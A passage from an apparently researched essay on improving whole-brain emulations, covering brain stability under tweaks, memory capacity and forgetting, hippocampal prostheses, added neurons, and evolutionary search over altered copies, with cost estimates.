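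Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. Temel and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of stimulation in the subthalamic nucleus, the usual target, and found mania or a milder form of it in about 4% of patients and personality change in under 0.5%. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) argued that ethicists had written a large literature about personality change based on very little clinical evidence. But when Lewis and colleagues (2015) asked patients and their carers a year after surgery, 22% of patients and 44% of carers said the patient's personality had changed. These figures probably differ partly because people define personality differently. Patients also change their medication after surgery and their disease progresses, so the stimulator may not cause every change that carers notice. Still, carers noticed changes that many patients didn't, which suggests that asking an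 altered emulation how it feels would be an inadequate test.

Drugs can also produce something like psychosis within minutes. Krystal and colleagues (1994) gave 19 healthy volunteers ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, in doses too low to make them unconscious. The volunteers became suspicious, had disorganised thoughts and perceived things strangely, as people with schizophrenia do. These effects soon wore off. Researchers altered the same receptors to make the Doogie mice, so they seem to be a promising but dangerous target for improvement.

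*Growing Up is Hard* claims that even a little too much dopamine can drive someone mad. The dopamine system seems to tolerate larger changes than that, at least for movement, since people with Parkinson's disease typically lose half or more of the dopamine in the affected regions before they develop obvious symptoms.

### How brains withstand large changes

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. These children usually lose half of their field of vision and fine control of one hand, but most can walk and many can talk. Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had this surgery as children. The remaining hemisphere contained the same main networks as an ordinary brain, but the connections between those networks were stronger.

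An adult emulation would probably recover less well from losing a hemisphere than these patients did. Their brains were still developing when they had surgery, and disease had often damaged the lost hemisphere long before, so the other one may already have taken over some of its work. The operation helps by stopping the diseased hemisphere from disturbing the healthy one. This partly supports Yudkowsky's argument, because it suggests that a brain may cope better with no signals from a region than with wrong ones.

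Very different settings can produce the same behaviour in a simple neural circuit. For example, a small group of neurons generates a rhythm that moves a lobster's stomach muscles. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, with different combinations of cells and synapse strengths. About 450,000 had a rhythm within the range measured in real animals, although the strength of a given synapse could differ greatly between them. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a similar result, with 7 of 15 parameters varying over more than 94% of their permitted range. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* reports that, in another model of the circuit, the rhythm survived changes to synapses better than changes to the cells'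 own ion channels.

The work of Prinz and colleagues is often cited as evidence of robustness. Many of their circuits met the test, but these were only about 2% of the total. The cascade model can show how there can be many good settings and far more bad ones. If a neuron connects to k others and has a probability p of making each one fire, then m = kp. Doubling the connections is harmless if p halves as well, since four connections with p = 0.245 and eight with p = 0.1225 both give m = 0.98. But if the number of connections stays the same, raising p by 3% pushes m above 1.

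A living brain can make some of these compensating changes by itself, through a process called homeostatic regulation. Neurons that are too active for too long tend to weaken their excitatory synapses or alter their channels, and neurons that are too quiet do the reverse. *Compensatory rearrangement of parvalbumin interneuron voltage‐gated sodium channel subunits* describes this process in mice with the mutation that causes Dravet syndrome. Some of their inhibitory neurons fire poorly during development but recover their fast firing by adulthood, when they have more of another type of sodium channel.

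The same process can do harm. O'Leary and colleagues (2014) modelled neurons that adjust their channels to keep their average activity near a target. When one type of channel was deleted, this compensation restored normal function in some neurons but stopped others from working. A neuron can return to its usual level of activity without returning to a useful pattern, because the regulation responds only to the level.

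Brains can therefore be both robust and fragile. They tolerate changes that leave important balances intact, or that happen slowly enough for regulation and learning to restore those balances. Problems arise when a change upsets a balance faster than the brain can respond, or in a way that its regulation can't detect or corrects wrongly. Many of Hanson's thousand tweaks could be harmless. But a tweak that makes someone noticeably cleverer has to change what some circuits do, and homeostatic regulation may counteract it or other circuits may need to adapt.

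An emulation would have this protection only if its makers modelled it. The first emulations might leave out the slow regulation of channels and synapses because it is hard to measure and takes a lot of computation to simulate. They could behave normally at the original settings but be much less stable than a living brain after a change.

### What small steps, monitoring and saved copies could catch

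In the cascade model, small steps would give operators warning of instability. If they raised m from 0.98 in steps of 0.5% of its original value, the average cascade would grow from 50 spikes to 66, 98, 189 and then 2,500 over the first four steps, and the fifth would make the network unstable. Operators who measured cascades after every step would see the growth accelerating and could stop after the third. A single step of 2.5% would take an apparently healthy emulation into a seizure without that warning.

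Homeostatic regulation could hide this warning. Suppose an emulation can reduce m by up to 10% to offset a disturbance, and each tweak raises m by 3%. The emulation can fully offset the first three tweaks, so cascades stay at 50 spikes. After the fourth tweak they reach 137, and the fifth makes the network unstable. Yudkowsky described this danger, in which earlier changes use up the brain's tolerance, but his argument doesn't account for monitoring. Operators of an emulation could record how far each channel and synapse had moved from its original setting, and stop when the adjustments neared their limit.

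Operators could look for early signs of a seizure in every small region of the emulation, which might reveal signs that the electrodes in Hagemann and colleagues' patients may have missed. They could also add one spike to one of two identical copies and count the difference in spikes, but they would need to average over many pairs because chaotic activity would soon make the copies diverge. However, even perfect records might give little warning of a sudden failure.

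Monitoring in ordinary conditions could also miss weaknesses that only a disturbance reveals, as *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains. In Dravet syndrome, for example, fever often sets off the first seizures. Operators could therefore test copies under simulated sleep loss, stress or illness before accepting a tweak, though this raises ethical questions about harming the copies.

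Restoring a saved state would undo even a severe failure, as long as somebody noticed it and was willing to act. A seizure or sudden psychosis would be obvious, but mania might be missed because it often feels good and can look like energy and confidence. An altered emulation might also object to losing its new personality, just as the Dutch patient preferred to keep the stimulator on. People could agree in advance on the signs that would trigger a restoration and have someone other than the altered copy check for them.

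These safeguards are weakest against harms that develop slowly. Bastiaens and colleagues (2013) followed 46 people with Parkinson's disease who were taking dopamine agonists. Eighteen developed a compulsive behaviour, typically about two years after starting the drug, and in one case after more than nine years. A month-long trial would have missed nearly all of them. An altered emulation could also pass every early test, then develop bad habits or delusions as it learned from slightly distorted rewards or perceptions. Its values could change so gradually that neither the emulation nor its friends noticed.

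Running the emulation at five times normal speed would shorten a two-year trial to about five months of outside time. But if such an emulation costs roughly $8,000 per subjective hour, the trial would cost about $140 million per copy. Each copy would also need a realistic life during the trial, with work, friends and temptations, because a gambling problem is unlikely to show up in someone who never has the chance to gamble.

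## Adding memory and neurons

A brain keeps its memories in the same synapses that it uses to see, talk and plan, so enlarging an emulation's memory would be harder than adding storage to a computer. Extra storage would help only if the emulation's neurons could write memories to it, find them again and keep them apart from older ones. Interference between memories seems to limit what people retain much more than lack of space does.

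### How a brain stores and loses a memory

When someone meets a new colleague, separate parts of the cortex respond to the face, the voice and the room. The hippocampus can link these responses after a single meeting. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes the roles of two hippocampal regions, CA3 and CA1. Cells in CA3 connect heavily to one another, so part of a pattern can reactivate the rest, which is how a face can bring back a name. CA1 combines CA3's output with signals from the cortex and passes the result on. During consolidation, which takes weeks to years, the hippocampus repeatedly reactivates the pattern, often during sleep, and connections within the cortex strengthen until the cortex can reproduce much of the memory without the hippocampus.

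Some of the best evidence for it came from Henry Molaison, whose surgeons removed most of both hippocampi in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories of events, but he remembered much of his childhood. He could still learn skills, such as tracing a shape he saw only in a mirror.

A synapse has to keep its strength for years even though its molecules break down. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) puts their lifetimes at a few hours to a few months. One possible solution is a cluster of molecules that works like a switch. If most of the molecules are active, they activate each new one that joins, so the cluster keeps its state as its molecules are replaced. An emulation could store the strength as a number, which doesn't wear out.

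That wouldn't stop an emulation from forgetting. In the models that Fusi reviews, memories fade because later memories alter the same synapses, regardless of how much time has passed. A memory can also survive in the synapses but become unreachable because no cue reactivates it.

### How much a brain could hold

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) used synapse size to estimate how precisely a synapse can set its strength. In rat hippocampus, one fibre sometimes forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have had the same history of activity, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely their size is set. The sizes within a pair typically differed by only about 8%, while sizes across the whole sample varied by a factor of 60. That range contains about 26 distinguishable sizes, so a synapse's size can store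 log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses, this comes to 59 terabytes.

That total is very uncertain. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, which gives a range of 6 to 590 terabytes. Bartol and colleagues based their estimate of bits per synapse on only 20 pairs of synapses from three rats. Samavat and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same hippocampal region with a different method and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits. Bromer and colleagues (2018) found only 2.7 bits in a neighbouring region, rising to 3.7 half an hour after strong stimulation. Capacity could also be higher than these figures imply, because the brain stores information in the pattern of connections between neurons as well as in their strength. A synapse that could form on any of 1,000 neighbouring cells would hold another 10 bits in its location.

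People seem to retain far less than this. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, analysed experiments in which people studied text, pictures, words or music and took sensitive tests minutes to days later. He compared their scores with those of people who hadn't seen the material, to allow for guessing. Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that people retained close to two bits per second whatever the material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to a little over 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes. The synapse estimate is about 470,000 times 10⁹ bits.

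This gap doesn't mean that people leave almost all of their memory empty. Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle, and he later published an article called *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Synapses also have to process information, and he speculated that people can recall facts so flexibly because their brains have far more hardware than storage alone requires. An outside observer could read the 4.7 bits by measuring a synapse, but a brain has to recover a memory through the firing of neurons. Bartol and colleagues calculate that it would have to average over many spikes, often for minutes, to use a synapse's full precision.

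Research on artificial networks suggests that repetition matters too, and people often get only one chance to learn something. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that language models could store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only about one bit when it appeared 100 times.

The gap suggests that the brain is limited by how quickly it can take in lasting information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put human throughput at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about 10⁹. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower figure counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts but the force of the keystroke doesn't. Filling 59 terabytes would take 1.5 million years at 10 bits per second, but less than six days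 at the rate of the senses. Researchers dispute the 10-bit figure, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes, but even at 100 times that rate, the raw space would last for thousands of years. Doubling an emulation's synapses wouldn't by itself make it learn faster.

### Why fast learning causes forgetting

A brain with plenty of room can still lose memories quickly if new ones keep changing the same synapses. Fusi illustrates this with synapses that are either strong or weak. Suppose each new memory has a probability q of changing any given synapse. A memory starts out in a share q of the synapses, and each later memory overwrites a share q of those. After t more memories, its strength relative to the background noise is roughly

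√N × q × (1 − q)^t,

where N is the number of synapses. The table uses N = 10¹⁴ and treats a memory as lost when its strength falls to 1. It also assumes that every memory involves every synapse.

| q | Strength when new | Later memories before it is lost | Gain from doubling the synapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5,000,000 | 22 | Less than 1 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,150 | 34 |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 2.3 million | 350,000 |

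If a brain with q = 0.01 formed one new memory a minute, it would lose each memory after 19 hours, and doubling its synapses would extend that by about half an hour. With q = 0.000001, it would keep each memory for more than four years, but new memories would be so faint that a slightly misleading cue could prevent recall. Theorists call this the trade-off between plasticity and stability.

Giving each synapse more possible strengths increases memory capacity by a limited amount. Fusi and Abbott showed in 2007 that if a synapse has to pass through m strengths to get from one limit to the other, capacity grows by a factor of at most m², which is 676 for 26 strengths. Capacity still grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses, so enlarging the brain remains an inefficient way to add memory. These results apply to very large numbers of synapses, however. Barrett and van Rossum calculate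 in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (2008) that with about as many synapses per neuron as real brains have, synapses whose strength changes in steps can store nearly as much as synapses whose strength varies continuously.

Another remedy is to use fewer synapses for each memory. If each used a random 1% of them, a memory with q = 0.01 would survive about 92,000 later ones, 80 times as many as before, though it would start out a tenth as strong. Lin and colleagues (2025) found something similar in language models. Teaching a model new facts by adjusting all its parameters reduced its score on older questions by 89%. When they adjusted only a few slots in an added memory layer for each fact, its score fell by 11%, and it learned the new facts equally well. Extra neurons in an emulation's hippocampus might help in the same way, by letting memories overlap less.

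### Synapses that work on several timescales

Real synapses contain chemical processes that run at very different speeds. *Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) shows how this could protect old memories without making new ones faint. It compares a synapse to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength. A new memory adds or removes liquid there, and the change slowly spreads to the others. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube half as wide, so the later beakers respond very slowly. After a brief disturbance, they bring the level in the first beaker back towards where it was, which preserves older memories.

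In this model, the number of memories a brain can keep grows almost in proportion to its number of synapses. In the best earlier models with limited synaptic strengths, it grew only with the square root of that number. Benna and Fusi estimate that with 10¹⁴ synapses, the improvement could be nearly ten-million-fold. The number of beakers needed grows only with the logarithm of the memory's lifetime. The model also reproduces the finding that people remember best when they space out their study sessions. Liquid spills over if sessions are too close together, and the effect of each session drains away before the next if they are too far apart.

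Nobody knows how closely real synapses follow this scheme. Benna and Fusi proposed strengthening and weakening a synapse about 1,000 times in random order, then checking whether traces of old changes fade as slowly as the model predicts. If evolution has already built such synapses, an emulation could only extend the advantage by adding beakers. Each extra beaker makes the slowest timescale four times longer. With 12 beakers, it is about 34 million memories, or 64 years at one memory a minute. Adding two more would lengthen it to about 1,000 years but make new memories about 7% weaker. At one byte each, two extra numbers for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would fill the memory of another 2,500 H100 chips, though slower and cheaper memory might be enough for numbers that rarely change.

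Operators would have to tune some of these parameters much more carefully than others. The model still works despite large errors in the sizes of the beakers and tubes, but its memory collapses if strengthening and weakening are out of balance, or if the beakers leak. This fits the earlier finding that mice whose synapses strengthened more but weakened less remembered worse than ordinary mice.

Operators could also adjust the learning rate in selected regions, the share of cells that respond to each event, or how often the hippocampus replays a memory. Experiments on people give some support for increasing replay. Playing sleepers a sound they heard while learning something seems to reactivate the memory. Hu and colleagues (2020) pooled 91 such experiments and found that memory improved by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. Operators could choose exactly which patterns an emulation replays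 and give it as much extra sleep as it needed.

### Whether remembering more is useful

A few people already remember far more of their lives than others do. People with highly superior autobiographical memory can often name the weekday of a date decades ago and describe what they did that day. Scientists first described the condition in 2006 in Jill Price, who found her constant recollections exhausting and called her memory a burden.

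LePort and colleagues (2016) found that people with highly superior autobiographical memory remembered the past week about as well as other people did, but remembered much more after a month, a year or ten years. This suggests they forget less rather than take in more at the time. They generally perform about as well as other people on standard laboratory memory tests, and Patihis and colleagues (2013) found them just as likely as others to form false memories. Their brains can evidently keep many more personal details for decades, but this doesn't seem to make them better thinkers. Many of them also have obsessive habits and go over their memories often, so rehearsal may explain some of the difference.

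Forgetting can be useful when circumstances change. When Shuai and colleagues (2010) blocked a protein called Rac in fruit flies, a memory that normally faded within hours lasted for more than a day. In later experiments, flies that couldn't activate Rac-dependent forgetting had trouble adjusting when researchers swapped which smell came with an electric shock. Richards and Frankland (2017) argue that losing details also helps an animal generalise. Somebody who has visited a hundred restaurants mostly needs to know how restaurants work, and detailed memories of each visit could make that harder to learn.

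An emulation with a larger memory wouldn't necessarily have these problems. Much of the harm seems to come from unwanted old memories intruding, so better control over recall might prevent it. That would require changing the circuits that select memories, which is harder than making synapses last longer. A historian or a doctor might benefit greatly from keeping details that other people lose, but someone whose job changed every year might do better with an ordinary memory.

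### Hippocampal prostheses

Operators of an emulation could also try to help the hippocampus form memories better. To do this in living brains, researchers have tested a device that records spikes in CA3, predicts how CA1 should respond, and stimulates CA1 to produce that response. In *Memory Prosthesis*, researchers chemically damaged the connection between the two regions in rats. The rats then succeeded on a memory task less than 50% of the time without the device and more than 90% with it. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, stimulation patterns taken from some rats improved the performance of others.

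Hampson and colleagues (2018) tried the method on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Each patient saw an image and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. They fitted a model to the activity of that patient's neurons during successful trials and used it to guide the stimulation. Performance improved by 37% over each patient's baseline, and by 35% in a later recognition test.

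Results from a simpler method were more mixed. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024) tested a fixed stimulation pattern for each category of image. Performance changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, improving in roughly 15% and declining in roughly 8%. Nearly all the gains were in people who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

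These devices try to reproduce the activity that a patient's hippocampus generates when it works well. They could make it work well more often, but they don't add storage. An emulation's operators could apply the same method to every hippocampal neuron instead of a few dozen, and use copies of the emulation to find out which patterns helped. A healthy person's gain would depend on how often their hippocampus fails to record things they want to remember.

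### Inserting new neurons

Engineers know how to enlarge an artificial neural network without changing its behaviour. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) described a way to copy one unit together with its incoming connections and then halve the outgoing connections of both copies. If the original unit had output h and an outgoing connection of strength v, the next layer still receives

(v/2)h + (v/2)h = vh.

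Small random differences then let the copies learn different things. Another method adds units whose outgoing connections start at zero, so the units have no effect until training strengthens those connections.

Wu and colleagues (2024) used the second approach to add eight blocks of units to a language model that had 32. They froze the original parameters and trained only the new blocks on computer code and mathematics. The enlarged model's score on a programming test rose from 13% to 29%, while its scores on general language tests hardly changed. An emulation that needed to learn a new profession without losing the old one would need roughly this result. But preserving behaviour at the start doesn't guarantee the best result. Du and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of enlarging language models and found that stacking copies of trained layers saved more training than methods that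 preserved the model's behaviour, even though stacking disrupts the model at first.

In an emulation, two copies of a neuron would behave like the original only if they fired together. If each had its own random noise, their spikes would drift apart and the cells they connect to would receive a smoother signal. Adding neurons with no initial output would be safer. But nobody knows the brain's full learning rule, so operators couldn't simply train them as engineers train a language model. The new neurons would have to learn from the emulation's experience, through its own plasticity.

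The mouse hippocampus naturally keeps producing neurons in adulthood, but the new cells can interfere with old memories. Akers and colleagues (2014) increased neuron production in adult mice after the mice had learned to fear a place, and the mice forgot more of what they had learned. The new cells presumably changed the circuits that stored the memory. An emulation's operators could freeze the older synapses while new neurons learned, as Wu and colleagues did, but this would also stop the emulation from updating its old skills. Replaying old memories during training might protect them with less loss of flexibility.

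### What brain size predicts

Some people expect larger brains to think better in general. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, suggests that extra parallel computing power could act like a larger working memory, letting a mind consider more things at once. He also cites correlations between brain size and intelligence in rats, in humans and across species.

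Recent studies have found a weaker correlation between brain volume and intelligence in humans than the 0.33 to 0.4 mentioned earlier. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) put it at 0.24 after combining 88 studies, and Nave and colleagues (2019) found 0.19 in more than 13,000 British adults. Human brain volume has a standard deviation of about 10% of the average, and IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If the whole correlation were causal, a brain 10% larger would raise IQ by about 3.6 points (0.24 × 15), or 2.9 points if the correlation is 0.19. Lee and colleagues (2019) found that siblings with larger brains also tended to score higher, so differences between families don't explain the whole correlation. But men's brains are about 10% larger than women's on average and their average IQ scores are nearly equal, although test designers have to some extent chosen questions that balance the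 scores.

Extending the same line to a brain twice the size would predict a gain of 36 points, but nobody has measured human brains near that size. The location of the extra neurons also matters. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Extra neurons also don't reliably increase working memory. Rhesus monkeys have less than a tenth as many neurons as people, yet Buschman and colleagues (2011) found that trained monkeys could keep track of about as many coloured squares as people can.

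Experiments that add neurons are more informative than correlations. Xing and colleagues (2021) gave mice a gene found only in humans, which enlarged their cortex and increased the number of neurons in its upper layers. As adults, the mice adapted better on a memory task when the correct location changed. But the extra neurons had been there since before birth and had developed with the rest of the brain. An adult emulation given the same number of extra neurons might need years of experience before they became useful. It might also gain less from them, because its existing neurons would already have learned to perform most of the brain's functions.

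### Growing old at high speed

Hanson expects emulations to become inflexible even if their hardware never deteriorates, because complex systems lose flexibility as they adapt to particular conditions. Most emulations in his forecast work at a subjective age of 50 or more, near their peak. Within a few subjective centuries, they can no longer compete with younger emulations and have to retire. At 1,000 times human speed, that could take less than four months of real time.

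Nobody has lived beyond 122, so this claim rests mainly on an analogy with other systems, such as old software. Elderly people learn more slowly, but much of this slowing probably comes from biological damage that an emulation could leave out. Ramscar and colleagues (2014) argued that some of it comes from knowledge itself. In their simulations, a model trained on more text took longer to retrieve the right word because it had more words to search through. If they are right, an emulation would keep slowing down even if its makers removed every effect of bodily ageing.

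Artificial networks can also become less able to learn without physically wearing out. Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained a network on thousands of successive tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from as high as 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a much simpler network achieves. They prevented the decline by continually resetting a few rarely used units. This suggests that fresh neurons could help an old emulation keep learning. But they measured only how well the network learned each new task. An emulation would also need to keep its old skills, and a rarely used neuron might hold an important memory.

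Making memories last longer could make an old emulation even less adaptable. In Benna and Fusi's model, a synapse that has strengthened many times soon returns to its old strength after something weakens it, because slower-changing variables within the synapse restore it. Adding even slower variables would help a 300-year-old emulation remember its youth, but would also make long-held habits harder to change. Adding neurons with fast-changing synapses would work better, provided the emulation's brain learned to rely on them instead of its centuries-old circuits.

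Hanson's alternative is to replace old workers with younger copies. An employer that had saved a copy of an emulation at age 50 could restart it and train it in the new field, without risking any change to its brain. Adding capacity would be worthwhile mainly for an emulation whose later centuries of experience were too valuable to lose and too difficult to teach.

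## Searching for better variants by copying and testing

People who can copy and alter an emulation could try to improve it without knowing how it works. The procedure is short:

1. Save the emulation that will serve as the parent.
2. Make n copies and alter each one at random, for example by raising or lowering the strength of every receptor type by a few per cent.
3. Give every altered copy, or variant, the same test in the same surroundings.
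4. Take the variant with the best score and restore it to its state before the test, so that it can't remember the questions.
5. Make that variant the new parent and repeat.

Computer scientists call this an evolutionary algorithm. The operators have to know how to change a parameter and score a test, but not why one variant does better than another.

In 2016 Alex Mennen argued on an online forum that people could probably make emulations more intelligent by altering copies and testing them, even before they understood brains. He accepted that the average alteration would do harm and that the search would produce many badly damaged copies. Hanson is more pessimistic in *The Age of Em*, arguing, in Mennen's summary, that brains are too fragile for random changes and that nobody knows enough about them to choose better ones. Mennen replied that brains seem surprisingly resilient, since people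 can function after losing a hemisphere, and that electrical stimulation already improves performance on some narrow tasks. When Mennen asked him, Hanson didn't seem very confident that the method would fail to raise emulations' intelligence, but he didn't expect such gains to change their society dramatically.

Resilience helps Mennen's case less than it might seem to. Fewer variants would break down, but a brain that compensates for harmful changes would probably also compensate for some helpful ones. The variants would then differ little from their parent, leaving little to select.

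### What the best of many variants would gain

Suppose random alterations change an ability by m points on average, and their effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s. If operators test n variants and keep the one with the best score, its expected gain over the parent is

m + r × i(n) × s.

Here r is the correlation between the variants' test scores and their true ability, and i(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Animal breeders use a similar formula to predict how much a herd will improve.

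Nobody knows m, s or r for a brain. As an illustration, the table uses m = −3, s = 3 and r = 0.7, on a scale like IQ.

| Variants tested | i(n) | Expected true gain | Gain suggested by the winner's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.8 | 10.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.1 | 13.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 7.2 | 17.8 |

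In this example, about 84% of variants are worse than their parent, but the best of 100 is usually better. So Mennen could be right that the search works even if Hanson is right that most random changes do harm.

The gains flatten because extreme values become rare very quickly in a normal distribution. Doubling i(n) from its value at 1,000 variants would take about 12 billion variants. Large improvements may be even rarer than in a normal distribution, since evolution has presumably already found many of the simple ones.

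The last column is higher than the true gain because the variant with the best score tends to be lucky as well as able. Operators who trusted the first score would greatly overestimate their progress, so they would need to retest the winner with new questions.

They would also have to choose how strongly to alter the variants. Suppose that doubling the strength of the alterations doubles the spread of effects but quadruples the average harm, and that the test's error stays the same. With 1,000 variants, halving the strength would cut the expected gain from 3.8 points to 1.4, because the test could barely distinguish the variants. Doubling the strength would raise the gain to 5.3, but tripling it would cut the gain to 0.6.

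### Too many combinations to try

Thirty on-or-off tweaks can be combined in 2³⁰ ways, or about a billion, so a search that had to find one particular combination would be hopeless.

If the tweaks acted independently, however, operators could learn all their effects from far fewer tests. They could switch on a random half of the tweaks in each of 1,000 variants. For any one tweak, they would compare the 500 or so variants that had it with the 500 or so that didn't. About 250 variants would have both tweaks in any given pair, so the same results would also give rougher estimates for all 435 pairs. The search becomes impractical only when an improvement depends on many tweaks together and smaller combinations give no hint of it.

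An emulation also has far more than 30 numbers to adjust, including the strengths of perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses. Most of those numbers might hardly affect a given ability. Whether the search is feasible depends on how many directions matter, where a direction is a particular combination of changes, such as strengthening one set of synapses while weakening another.

### Random search in large artificial networks

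Artificial networks provide the best evidence that random search can work with billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it on language models with up to eight billion. They made 30 variants per generation by adding a small random number to every parameter. Each variant then solved arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 100, 50, 6 and 3 to make 950. Instead of keeping the best variant, they changed the parent's parameters by

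(α/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where N is the number of variants, εᵢ is the random alteration in variant i, and α sets the size of the step. Zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which that variant's score was above or below the average. The parent therefore moves towards alterations that did well and away from those that did badly.

A model with seven billion parameters went from solving 31% of the puzzles to 67%. The usual method, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, reached 55%. Earlier researchers typically used 10,000 or more variants per generation, even though their networks had at most a few million parameters.

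Random search can even succeed when no variant beats its parent. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) tracked language models learning small Sudoku puzzles and arithmetic. For much of training, all 30 variants did worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving.

In the earlier example, if alterations are three times as strong, the average variant loses 27 points and the best of 30 still loses about 10. Most of that loss comes from the size of the alteration, so applying the best variant's alteration at a third of its strength cuts the harm to a ninth but the benefit only to a third, for an expected gain of about 3 points. An emulation's operators could therefore learn from a batch in which every variant did worse than its parent. When Dailey and colleagues scaled down the best of 30 alterations in a similar way, their model improved. It improved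 faster with the weighted average, which keeps what the good alterations have in common and cancels much of the rest. Smaller alterations produced more variants that beat the parent, but the model learned more slowly.

Dailey and colleagues also calculate how much of each step is wasted. In a simplified model with d parameters and N variants, the parent moves a distance α in the helpful direction and about α√((d − 1)/N) in random directions. With seven billion parameters and 30 variants, the random part is about 15,000 times longer. The method can work only because most of those random directions barely affect the score. With 10¹⁴ synapses and 1,000 variants, the random part would be over 300,000 times longer. But if only 1,000 directions affected the ability, the random movement that affected it would be about as long as the helpful movement.

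The alterations should also be smaller when there are more parameters. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that for a wide class of problems, the search reliably follows the slope of the score if the alteration to each parameter shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of parameters, d, grows. Going from seven billion parameters to 10¹⁴ would mean making each alteration at least 120 times smaller.

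Few directions do seem to matter when people adapt a trained language model to a task. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one fixed list of numbers for each layer of a model and added it to the layer's activity for every question. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, the same as with a standard method that trained roughly 100 times as many numbers. They conclude that the models already had the necessary abilities and the training only brought them out. When they kept only the part of the standard method's changes that was the same for every question, it preserved 85% of the gain on the 17 tasks, but 74% when the model had to learn something arbitrary and new, such as a made-up letter code. A search that mostly brings out existing abilities could still be valuable, but it might not take an emulation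 far beyond the original person at their best.

### Improved variants or a better vote?

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 random variants of each language model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of problems, and had those 50 vote on each new answer. They report that this often matched reinforcement learning without repeated cycles. In larger models, a higher share of the alterations close to the original model were helpful. Those helpful alterations mostly produced specialists, which got better at one kind of task and worse at others.

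Part of the improvement was superficial. In one test of school mathematics, 19 percentage points of the gain came from putting answers in the format the marking program required, and 12 came from solving problems the original had got wrong.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains but found that altering the networks wasn't necessary. They left a model's parameters unchanged and gave each copy a fixed random preference for some words over others. After the same selection and voting, the copies solved 81% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 63% for one unaltered model and 75% for copies with altered parameters. On strong models, even a vote among varied answers from one unaltered model captured most of the gain.

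Operators could likewise have 50 unaltered copies of an emulation work on a problem separately and vote. That might remove many careless errors, but the copies would share the original's blind spots, and the vote would take 50 times as much computation as one copy's answer. Voting also wouldn't produce a better mind. This criticism doesn't apply to the methods of Qiu and colleagues or Dailey and colleagues, which end with a single improved model that needs no vote.

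### How far a brain resembles these networks

Experience shapes both brains and trained networks, and both can lose or change many parts without failing. Gan and Isola found that training is essential for random search, which achieved almost nothing on untrained networks. It also achieved little on very small trained ones. They also point to the Baldwin effect, an old idea in biology that evolution favours brains that need only small changes to gain many useful skills. If that is right, many small alterations might improve an emulation.

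But the networks had more room to improve than an experienced surgeon or programmer, who has already spent years adapting to the work. The seven-billion-parameter model failed two-thirds of the arithmetic puzzles at the start. In Gan and Isola's simplest experiment, random alterations to a network trained only on straight lines didn't improve its performance on them, because it was already nearly perfect. A person who has practised one job for decades may be more like that network.

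An emulation would also be noisier to test. Qiu and colleagues had each model always choose its most likely next word, so differences between variants came only from their parameters. Brain activity is probably chaotic, so even a trivial alteration would soon change which thoughts occurred to an emulation during a test. Operators would need to ask many questions to separate luck from ability. A strongly altered brain could also have seizures or become psychotic, problems with no close equivalent in these language models.

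The number of questions would also be a serious problem. In Dailey and colleagues' experiments, 30 variants each answered 800 questions in each of 500 generations, for a total of 12 million answers. If an emulation took five minutes per question, this would take a million subjective hours and cost about $8 billion at $8,000 an hour.

Operators could narrow the search by altering cell types instead of individual synapses. If a brain has about 3,000 cell types with ten adjustable settings each, there are 30,000 settings to search. But natural selection has already acted on many changes of this kind, so the remaining gains might be small.

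### What a test costs

Testing 1,000 variants for 40 subjective hours each would cost $320 million at $8,000 an hour. A fleet of 20,000 chips running at five times real time would take eight hours per variant, or about 11 months to test them all one after another. Testing them all in the same eight hours would take 20 million chips.

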